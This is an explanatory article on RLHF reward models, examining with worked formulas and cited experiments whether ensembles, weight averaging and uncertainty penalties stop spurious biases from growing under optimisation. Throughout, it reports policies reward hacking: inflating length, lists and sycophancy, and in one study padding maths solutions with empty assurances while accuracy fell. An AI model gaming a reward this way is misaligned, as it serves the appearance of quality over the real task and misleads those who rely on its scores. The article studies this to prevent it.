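# Do robust reward models stop spurious biases from growing during policy optimisation?

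## How does a small bias in a reward model become a large one in the policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers use it for goals that are hard to write as rules, such as helpfulness or tone. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then tune the language model to earn a high score from it. The score is a stand-in for what people want. Lambert (2025) calls it "at best a proxy objective" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

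Reward models pick up spurious biases, which means they favour features that do not themselves make a response better. Length is the best-known example, and others include list format and particular words. A bias that looks slight in the reward model can make the favoured feature very common in the tuned model's answers. Researchers have designed several kinds of reward model to prevent this. Whether these designs can work depends on how the bias grows, which can mostly be explained with simple arithmetic.

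### From preference pairs to a tuned policy

RLHF has three basic steps. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions. The developer then collects preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt labelled with the one a rater preferred, and trains the reward model on them. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

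The language model in this setting is usually called the policy. It is a distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before the last step.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, so it pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The label records which response was preferred but not why. If longer responses are preferred slightly more often in the data, a reward model that gives some credit for length will usually have a lower loss than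 one that gives none.

The policy step then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimises this objective in many small, bounded updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which has the same objective but trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without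 changing the policy's weights.

### What a fixed bonus does to the odds

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one, so the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Now split the responses into those that have some feature, say a bulleted list, and those that do not. Suppose the reward model adds a bonus d for the feature, and suppose everything else that it scores has the same distribution in both groups. The reweighting for everything else then cancels between the groups, and only the bonus remains:

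new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(d/β)

The bias rate is the share of responses with the feature, and the odds are that share divided by the share without it. For example, if a feature appears in 10% of the reference policy's responses, its odds are 1 to 9.

| Bonus d | KL coefficient β | Odds multiplied by | Bias rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 | 69% |
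| 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 403 | 98% |

A bonus of 0.6 is realistic. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which the reward model gave an average score of 5.84 to responses containing the word "AI" and 5.23 to similar responses without it.

Halving the bonus d cuts the bias rate from 69% to 33%, which is a real gain if the developer leaves β unchanged. Halving β as well returns the rate to 69%, because the formula depends only on the ratio d/β. A smaller bias therefore lets the developer optimise about twice as hard before the feature reaches the same level, but it doesn't stop the feature from growing. The rate stays at its original level for every β only if d = 0. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same limit for rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid, showing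 that any advantage in validity outweighs closeness to the original model when β is small enough.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies, so the raw size of a bonus means little by itself. If a new design halves the bonus for lists but also halves the score difference between good and bad answers, the policy will improve more slowly, the developer will probably lower β to recover the lost quality, and the lists will return. A design helps if it shrinks the bonus relative to the reward for quality.

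Keeping β high slows the growth of a bias, but it also restrains useful changes to the policy. In experiments on mathematical reasoning with GRPO, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a larger KL coefficient of 0.04 delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy. Training collapse is a different problem from a spurious bias, but the trade-off is similar. The KL penalty is also a weak guard against a surface feature. If 10% of the reference policy's responses have the feature, a policy that matches the reference except that it produces only responses with the feature has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, however long the responses are. At β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.46. With a bonus of 0.6 for the feature, going from 10% to 100% raises the average reward by 0.54, so even this crude change gains more reward than the penalty removes.

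A very small bias in the preference data can become a large one in the policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose working conditions shift a preference from 50% to 53%. Under Bradley-Terry, that shift becomes a reward gap of about 0.12. With β = 0.2, the formula predicts that a feature found in 10% of responses will rise to 17%. With β = 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in a GRPO run, the same feature rises to 98%. The 3-point shift is illustrative, not measured, and reward models differ in scale, so the 98% is not a forecast for that run.

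These figures describe the exact optimum, which real runs of PPO or GRPO may not reach because they stop after a limited number of steps and the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. The effect of a bonus also depends on how common the feature is at the start. A bonus that raises a feature's rate from 10% to 69% would raise a rate of 0.1% only to 2%, and a feature the reference policy never produces stays at zero.

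### The same calculation for Best-of-N

Best-of-N has no β, and N takes its place as the measure of pressure. Let p be the share of the policy's responses that have the feature. If responses with the feature always outrank the others, the selected response lacks it only when all N draws lack it:

bias rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A feature that appears in 20% of responses rises to 36% when selecting from two draws, 59% from four, 83% from eight and 97% from sixteen. If the feature is unrelated to the score, its rate stays at 20% regardless of the number of draws.

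Real cases fall between these two. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the feature raises them by half a standard deviation. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 draws then raises the feature's rate from 20% to about 37%. With a shift half as large, the rate rises to about 28%, and a larger N increases it further. Hahm and colleagues measured a rise from 45% to 97% at N = 16 in one set-up and from 20% to 60% in another. The formula treats p as the same for every prompt. If a policy shows the feature often on some prompts and almost never on others, the average rate grows more slowly.

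Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change which response it selects. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the general result. The change in the bias rate equals N times the covariance, among the original policy's responses, between having the feature and the response's reward quantile raised to the power N − 1. When N is large, that power is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring responses, so the bias rate after selection depends mostly on how common the feature is among them.

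Choosing the best of sixteen samples applies mild optimisation pressure compared with reinforcement learning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of Best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 at N = 16. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence in the paper's experiments.

### Three routes to growth

The bonus d in the formula is the credit that the reward model gives to the feature itself. This credit is one way for a bias to grow, and it comes from the preference data. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it, can create a reward gap between the two groups. When the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, the average gap is positive if and only if the average log-odds of preferring the response with the feature are positive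 over those pairs.

Responses with a feature can be favoured in most kinds of comparison and still get a lower average score, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. For example, if they win nine kinds of comparison with 55% probability and a tenth with only 1%, their average log-odds of winning are about −0.28. Random errors in the labels tend to average out as the dataset grows, so they are less of a worry than a shared bias, which does not average out.

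Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts how a bias changes under optimisation, using sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all of them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then ran Best-of-N with a separate policy. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher, and fell on the rest.

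A bias can also grow when the reward model gives no credit to the feature itself, as long as the policy's responses with the feature tend to be better. If the policy writes its best answers as lists, optimising for a score that measures only quality will make lists more common. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the quality advantage in place of the bonus. Hahm and colleagues observed such growth under reward models that, on matched pairs, scored responses without the feature higher. They saw no growth with a policy whose biased and unbiased responses were about equally good.

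Even a reward model without errors would not stop the growth in this case, because the growth does not come from an error. But the link between the feature and quality can also introduce an error into the reward model. Developers often build preference data from the policy's own responses, so the feature will appear mostly in the responses raters prefer, and a reward model trained on their labels may learn to reward the feature itself.

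Finally, a bias can also grow when the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards such responses, where superficial signs of quality dominate the reward model's score. The score can then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, a stage that researchers call overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues saw list-format answers go from roughly 8% of the preference data to about half of the policy's output, and summaries double in length. They suggest that policies can reach responses on which all the reward models in a group extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

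The KL penalty should in principle keep the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that it does not help when the preference data came from a different model, which they say is usually the case.

Here the bonus d depends on which responses the reward model scores, so a developer can no longer measure it once and treat it as a constant. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses on which a developer tests a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, the responses that the optimised policy produces. The bonus can be zero on the audit distribution but large on the policy's responses.

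Even an accurate average of reward differences over the original policy's responses can wrongly predict whether optimisation will make a feature more common. Suppose 95% of responses with the feature score 0.5 below those without it, and the other 5% score 2 above them. On average, the reward model penalises the feature by about 0.4. Under weaker optimisation (β = 2), the odds of the feature fall by 12%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 0.5), they triple because the exponential weighting gives the few high-scoring responses much more weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, so a test under weak optimisation does not establish whether the feature will become more common under strong optimisation.

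### What would count as prevention

A reward model prevents a bias from growing if, after optimisation, the bias rate is no higher than in the reference policy, the responses are at least as good as those from ordinary training, and no other spurious bias has increased instead.

Shapira and colleagues make the condition on the rate exact by requiring that the tuned policy show the unwanted behaviour no more often than the original one. They show that, of the policies that meet this requirement, the one closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum results from subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response that has the feature. In the simple case above, the penalty equals d, the whole bonus. Where the feature accompanies quality, the penalty must also cancel the quality advantage, so the corrected reward penalises good answers for a feature that may be harmless in itself. The correction needs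 a reliable detector for the feature, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

The condition on quality is needed because when β is very high, the policy barely changes, and so neither does any bias rate. Experimenters usually measure quality with a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the optimised policy's response to the initial policy's, counting ties as half. A fair comparison of two reward models uses bias rates measured at the same win rate. If a design has less bias only at a lower win rate, it may only have slowed optimisation overall.

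Lamparth and colleagues count a correction as successful only if true quality rises and no other spurious feature shifts. Features such as length and a confident tone tend to occur together, and a policy that can no longer gain reward through one may gain it through another. An experimenter who tracks only the corrected feature would record that as a success. Testing a correction therefore requires measuring more than one feature in the optimised policy's own responses.

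## Do ensembles of reward models stop the growth?

An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same task whose scores a developer combines into one reward. Developers hope the models make different mistakes. If one overrates a response, the others can lower the combined score, so the policy gains less from any single model's errors.

Ensembles reduce overoptimisation, sometimes to the point where experimenters no longer detect it, and often improve the tuned policy. They have been less effective against spurious biases, because reward models trained on the same preference data tend to reward the same features.

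### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine the members' scores is to take their mean. More conservative rules lower the reward when the members disagree. A developer can take the median or the minimum, or subtract a penalty from the mean, usually a multiple of the scores' standard deviation or variance.

Suppose five reward models in an ensemble score response A at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and response B at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 4.1. The 4.1 is probably a large error.

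| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Only the mean ranks B first. Taking the minimum protects against overrating as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it also rejects a good response that a single member underrates.

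Most of these rules assume that a score of 1 means the same thing for every member, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. This offset raises the mean equally for all responses to that prompt, so their ranking stays the same. But if one member's scores for a prompt are all 5 points below the others, the minimum is always that member's score, and the ensemble behaves like a single reward model on that prompt. Such offsets also distort the standard deviation. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training loss, 0.01 × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², which pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero and gives all members roughly the same zero point.

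### Shared and independent errors

The effect of an ensemble on a bias depends mostly on how far its members make the same mistake. The score of member m can be written as

r_m(x, y) = true quality + s(x, y) + e_m(x, y)

where s is the error that all members share and e_m is the error of member m alone.

Suppose all five members overrate lists by 0.5, and each member's score for any response also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the five scores cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.5/√5, or 0.22, but leaves the shared error at 0.5. Twenty members would cut the independent error to 0.11 and still leave the shared error at 0.5. By the formula in the previous section, a bonus of 0.5 at β = 0.2 takes a feature from 10% of responses to 58%, however many members the ensemble has.

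The conservative rules do no better in this example. The shared error moves all five scores together, so it doesn't change their spread. The standard deviation of the five scores averages about 0.42 for both lists and other responses, so subtracting it still leaves lists 0.5 ahead. The minimum is about 0.58 below the average for both, so using it also leaves lists 0.5 ahead.

A disagreement penalty shrinks the bonus for lists only when the ensemble members disagree more about lists than about other responses. This could happen if lists are rare in the preference data and the members extrapolate differently. But their disagreement need not match the error they share, so the penalty would cancel the bonus only by chance.

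Reducing the independent errors is still useful, because they make the choice between responses partly random. With Best-of-N, an ensemble will usually pick better responses than a single member would. At the same N, it will also favour responses with the shared bias slightly more, because the bonus of 0.5 is larger relative to the spread of the scores. An ensemble can therefore raise the win rate without lowering the bias rate.

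### Ensembles tested against a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provided the most favourable evidence for ensembles. Its experiment replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. The gold model labelled pairs of responses that the policy had produced before optimisation, and five much smaller reward models were trained on these labels. The five shared a pretrained base and the same 46,000 prompts. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

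Human raters disagree on perhaps a quarter of pairs or more, so Coste and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. They compared using the mean of the reward models' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The Best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The conservative rules showed no overoptimisation with either set of labels, but taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

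Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed the rest without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the policy's gold score considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance among ensemble members rose about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy optimised their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved to responses that some members overrated and others did not, which may explain why the penalty helped. Four or five members were enough for most of the benefit, and ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger or had more training data.

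This set-up favoured ensembles. Random label flips are unrelated to length, lists or any other feature, so they create little systematic bias for the ensemble members to share. The gold model also defines quality, so if it overrates long answers, the experiment counts length as a real improvement. The preference pairs came from the policy's own starting point, which is when a KL penalty is most useful. The main results are gold scores, so they don't show whether any particular feature became more common.

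### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in the same year, using human labels for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes between 220 million and 3 billion parameters. The versions of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare two kinds of ensemble. The five members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pretrained model, while those of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different one.

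One task was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Another was writing a helpful assistant's next reply. The third, XSum/NLI, was summarising news articles, with a reward for summaries that the article supports. The reward models for XSum/NLI learned from labels on individual texts rather than preference pairs.

The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. The 3-billion-parameter models for TL;DR averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores diverged under optimisation. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain thus disappeared under models from other pretraining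 runs, and scoring with models from the same run revealed less than half of that loss. Much of the error that members of a fine-tune ensemble appear to share is therefore independent between pretraining runs. This comparison cannot detect errors common to all the runs.

The gap persisted in larger models, at about 20% of the gain for the smallest models, 26% for the middle size and 24% for the largest. However, even the largest are small by current standards.

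Accordingly, pretrain ensembles did best in Best-of-N. The win rates below are against the policy before optimisation, using the largest reward models and the mean rule. An even larger T5 reward model judged the outputs.

| Reward | TL;DR, best of 64 | Helpful assistant, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

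The aggregation rule mattered less than the members' diversity. For the same pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean. The conservative rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models.

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their biases. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data, as the judge. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but under PaLM 2 there were more cases in reinforcement learning where the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

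Overoptimisation was clearest with the smallest reward models. On TL;DR, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the T5 judge's score from −0.40 to −1.78 for policies tuned against a single model. With a pretrain ensemble using the mean rule, it fell from −0.37 to −0.82. The ensemble prevented about two-thirds of the decline, but the policy still got worse as optimisation became stronger.

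### The features that kept growing

The growth in lists and summary length described in the previous section occurred under an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues tuned policies against the mean reward from a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models and against each member alone. They tracked several features of the output during reinforcement learning.

| Task | Feature | Result with the ensemble |
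|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers in list format | About 50% of answers, against about 8% in the preference data |
| TL;DR | Length of the summary | Doubled |
| TL;DR | Longest stretch of text shared with the post | Doubled |
| XSum/NLI | Length of the summary | Fell quickly |
| XSum/NLI | Share of numbers in the summary | Fell quickly |

The 8% figure for lists comes from the preference data. The policy's rate before reinforcement learning was probably close to this, since the policy had first been fine-tuned on the preferred responses. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a simple comparison of the two groups would not have predicted the increase. Training with any one of three of the five reward models alone also led to lists in about half of all answers. Averaging in the other two did not bring the rate below that level.

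The growth in length and copying can at least be traced to the raters, who slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more. Under optimisation, both length and copying doubled. The exponential formula leads us to expect this kind of amplification.

The factuality results have a different cause. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that the article could contradict, so it may deserve a high score for consistency. But the reward measures only consistency, not how informative the summary is, and adding more models that measure the same thing cannot correct this.

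These measurements cover only the mean rule. Each member alone produced the same trends in length and in the use of numbers, so taking the minimum or penalising disagreement would have had little disagreement to correct. The effect on lists is less certain. Only three members are known to have reached 50%, so either method might have helped somewhat.

Eisenstein and colleagues trace the extrapolation errors that ensemble members share to a known weakness of ensembles. The members' disagreement indicates their error well near the decision boundary, where the data leave it unclear which response is better, but can greatly understate it far from the training data.

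For example, suppose the preference data contain only short summaries and slightly favour the longer ones. Five reward models learn to add 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 points for every ten extra words. For a summary 100 words longer than any in the data, they add between 0.8 and 1.2 points, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean leaves a bonus of 0.86 points, which still grows with length. The developer would need to subtract more than seven standard deviations to stop that growth.

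A variance penalty grows with the square of the distance, so it must eventually outweigh the shared trend. But with a coefficient of 0.5, extra words would keep raising the penalised reward until the summary was 5,000 words too long. Real reward models don't extrapolate linearly, but the example shows that disagreement can rise steadily and still be far too small to offset a shared trend.

### Cheaper ensembles with a disagreement penalty

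Running five full reward models during reinforcement learning takes a lot of memory and computation. A method called WARM avoids this by averaging the members' weights into a single model. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a pretrained model's weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The five members of its ensemble share one base model and differ only in these matrices. For a base model of 7 billion parameters, training the ensemble updated only 1.25% as many parameters as full fine-tuning would.

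Members built this way were too similar, so Zhai and colleagues added a training term that pushes their matrices apart. With this term, the members' disagreement rose gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point. Without it, disagreement rose quickly at first and then gave little indication of which policies had gone too far.

They then tuned a summarisation policy with PPO and judged it with a gold reward model, which they had also used to relabel the preference data. Optimising the ensemble's mean reward still led to significant overoptimisation, even with the more diverse members. Subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from the mean removed the overoptimisation, at least as measured by the gold score. They caution that this penalty also discourages good but unusual responses.

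These results support the conclusion of Coste and colleagues that a disagreement penalty can work where a plain mean fails. They do not solve the problem of shared bias. Making the matrices more different can expose errors that similar members would have made together by chance, but all five members still learn from the same labels and base model. Zhai and colleagues measured gold scores and did not track any specific bias.

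### Distance from the data and worst-case rewards

If members can agree far from the data, a developer could measure the distance from the data directly, and Eisenstein and colleagues recommended research in this direction. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do so with a single reward model. The last step of a reward model multiplies an embedding e, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, by a set of weights. The uncertainty of the resulting score is

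U(x, y) = b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

The matrix M summarises the embeddings of the responses in the preference data, and b sets how cautious the estimate is. U is small for a response that resembles many training examples and large for one that differs in a direction the data rarely cover. In a test with a gold reward model, U rose as the learned reward diverged from the gold reward. The disagreement among three smaller reward models did not rise consistently on TL;DR, and neither did the disagreement in an ensemble of five.

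The training method, AdvPO, uses this estimate to define a set of plausible final-layer weights, then tunes the policy to do well under the worst weights in the set. This differs from taking the minimum reward for each response. Suppose one reward model scores two responses at 2 and 0, a second model scores them at 0 and 2, and the policy produces both equally often. Taking the minimum for each response gives the policy an average reward of 0. Under either model alone, the average is 1, so the worst case over the two models is also 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

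Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, soften the worst case further by mixing it with ordinary optimisation:

objective = λ × performance under a main reward model + (1 − λ) × performance under the worst model in the set

Their set consists of several scoring heads on one base model. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the main reward. Because the heads share a base model, they probably share many of its errors, as the members of a fine-tune ensemble do.

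Zhang and colleagues also tested AdvPO with reward models trained on human preferences, and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the responses. Against ordinary PPO, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons on TL;DR and lost 18%. On a dataset of assistant dialogues, it won 31%, lost 20% and tied the rest. Part of the advantage came from reference responses, which are acceptable example answers that AdvPO uses as a baseline. When PPO received the same reference responses, AdvPO won 55% of comparisons on TL;DR and lost 39%. AdvPO also beat an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a disagreement penalty, winning 77% and losing 20% on TL;DR. These comparisons measured overall quality, so they don't provide bias rates.

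The formula for U suggests that this method helps most with features that are rare in the preference data and that the policy reaches only under strong optimisation. It should help least with a feature such as length, which varies across the whole dataset. For example, suppose one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for lists and 0 otherwise, independent of the other coordinates, and let b = 5. If 100 responses in the preference data are lists, the uncertainty about a list's score is about 5/√100, or 0.5, which is enough to cancel a bonus of 0.5. If 10,000 responses are lists, the uncertainty is only 0.05, which cancels about a tenth of that bonus.

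More data makes this worse when raters consistently favour the feature, because the set of plausible weights narrows around a biased estimate. Eisenstein and colleagues make the related criticism that worst-case methods account for the limited number of preference pairs but not for uncertainty in what the model learned during pretraining.

### Panels of different models

Reward models that share pretraining or preference data may be too alike. A more diverse group would combine models from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They took rewards from existing language models rather than training reward models on preferences. They showed a model a problem and a solution, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward for a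 GRPO-style algorithm.

When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct and the final answer repeated many times. These are spurious features in the sense used here, but Rentschler and Roberts identified them by reading the outputs and did not report how often they appeared.

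The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother during training, but averaging did not prevent the late collapse. Accuracy on GSM8K again fell while the averaged reward rose, and the policy again found templates that most of the evaluators scored highly.

This is stronger evidence of shared error than a plain mean of scores would give, because a policy can hardly earn a high reward from averaged log-probabilities if one evaluator gives "Yes" a very low probability. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 31%. One limitation is that the policy was itself one of the four evaluators and changed during training, so only three were fixed.

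A small number of known answers worked better than additional evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable over the long run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Correct answers do not depend on the evaluators' judgement, so they can reduce an error that all the evaluators share. For preferences about style or helpfulness, a developer has no answer key and would need other evidence free of the raters' bias.

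## Does averaging the weights of reward models stop the growth?

Weight averaging merges the members of an ensemble into a single reward model, which takes less compute than running the full ensemble. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged reward models", introduced this method. A later design, UMM-RM, trains several sub-networks inside one reward model and then merges them.

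Weight averaging weakens errors that only some of the averaged models have learned, and it delayed overoptimisation in experiments. By the same reasoning, a bias that every model has learned remains after averaging. The experiments on both designs measured overall quality, not any particular bias.

### From several reward models to one

WARM starts from a single language model that already writes reasonable responses. The developer freezes this model, trains a scoring layer on top of it, and gives every member the same layer as its starting point. The developer then fine-tunes the whole model on the preference data M separate times. The merged model takes the average value of each parameter:

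φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

Averaging identical models would achieve nothing, so the runs must differ a little. Ramé and colleagues vary the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate, which is the share of the network randomly switched off during training. They also start some runs from earlier checkpoints of the original language model's fine-tuning. Training still takes M runs, but scoring a response takes no more compute than with one reward model.

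It is surprising that averaging weights works at all. Suppose a small network has two units. The first detects accuracy and adds a point, and the second detects rudeness and subtracts a point. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, so both networks give every response the same score. But averaging their weights cancels each unit's contribution, so the merged network scores every response 0.

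Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model mostly avoids this problem, because the units keep their roles and the weights stay in the same region. Researchers call the resulting property linear mode connectivity. For any mixture of two members' weights, accuracy is at least as high as the same mixture of their accuracies:

accuracy of (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ≥ (1 − λ) × accuracy of φ₁ + λ × accuracy of φ₂

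Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for pairs of reward models. The property does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights.

WARM can only merge reward models that share pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked best when each member came from a different pretraining run. Merging also discards the members' disagreement, so a developer can no longer penalise responses that the members score differently.

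### Why averaging weights differs from averaging scores

If the reward models' weights are close together, averaging their weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their scores. Each model's score then differs from the averaged model's score roughly in proportion to the differences between their parameters. These differences sum to zero over the models, so the mean of their scores is roughly the averaged model's score. In tests on pairs of reward models with clean labels, the two methods had almost the same accuracy.

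The model with averaged weights and the ensemble differed when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels at random. The averaged model agreed with the swapped labels less often, which means it had memorised fewer of them. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on correctly labelled training pairs, similar or better on held-out pairs, and better by at most about two percentage points on summaries from other language models.

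Ramé and colleagues base their explanation on a simplified reward model with two layers. The first layer extracts features from the response, and the second turns them into a score. A feature affects the score only if both layers use it, which they compare to a logical AND.

Suppose one run in five learns to reward the word "certainly". In that run, the first layer passes the feature on at strength 1 and the second multiplies it by 1. In the other four, both values are 0. Averaging the five scores leaves a bonus of 1/5, or 0.2. Averaging the weights leaves 0.2 in each layer, and the bonus is their product, 0.04. In general, if a share p of the runs learns a feature, then over many runs

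strength after averaging scores = p

strength after averaging weights = p²

With L layers, the second expression becomes p^L. Different runs memorise different wrong labels, so p is small for the features involved and averaging the weights nearly removes them. A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full strength under both methods.

### What this means for a shared bias

The table applies this argument to a bonus of 0.5 for lists. It uses the exponential formula from the first section, with β = 0.2 and lists in 10% of the reference policy's responses, and assumes that every run learns to reward quality.

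| Runs that learned the bonus | Bonus, averaged scores | Bias rate | Bonus, averaged weights | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 15% | 0.02 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.125 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.45 | 51% | 0.405 | 46% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 58% | 0.50 | 58% |

Averaging weights has a clear advantage when half the runs learn a bias, but none when they all do. The advantage in the upper rows is probably larger than it would be for real reward models, because the theory assumes that features are independent and that each run learns a feature completely or not at all. The two methods' near-identical accuracies on clean labels suggest that they usually behave much alike.

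The biases that developers worry about most are likely to be near the bottom of the table. Length is easy to detect and varies across the whole dataset, so a reward model can learn it in any training run. Ramé and colleagues note that tired or confused raters may fall back on length, bullet points or politeness. They discuss this as a form of label noise, but it biases the labels in a consistent direction, unlike the random swaps in their test.

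Weight averaging could even make such a bias relatively stronger. Suppose all runs learn the bonus of 0.5 for lists, but only 80% learn a subtle sign of good reasoning. Averaging scores keeps 80% of the reward for reasoning, while averaging weights keeps 64%. To restore the original pressure towards good reasoning, the developer would have to lower β from 0.2 to 0.16 with averaged scores, or to 0.128 with averaged weights. Lists would then reach 72% or 85% of responses, respectively. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice, but it follows from the same theory that explains WARM's resistance to label noise.

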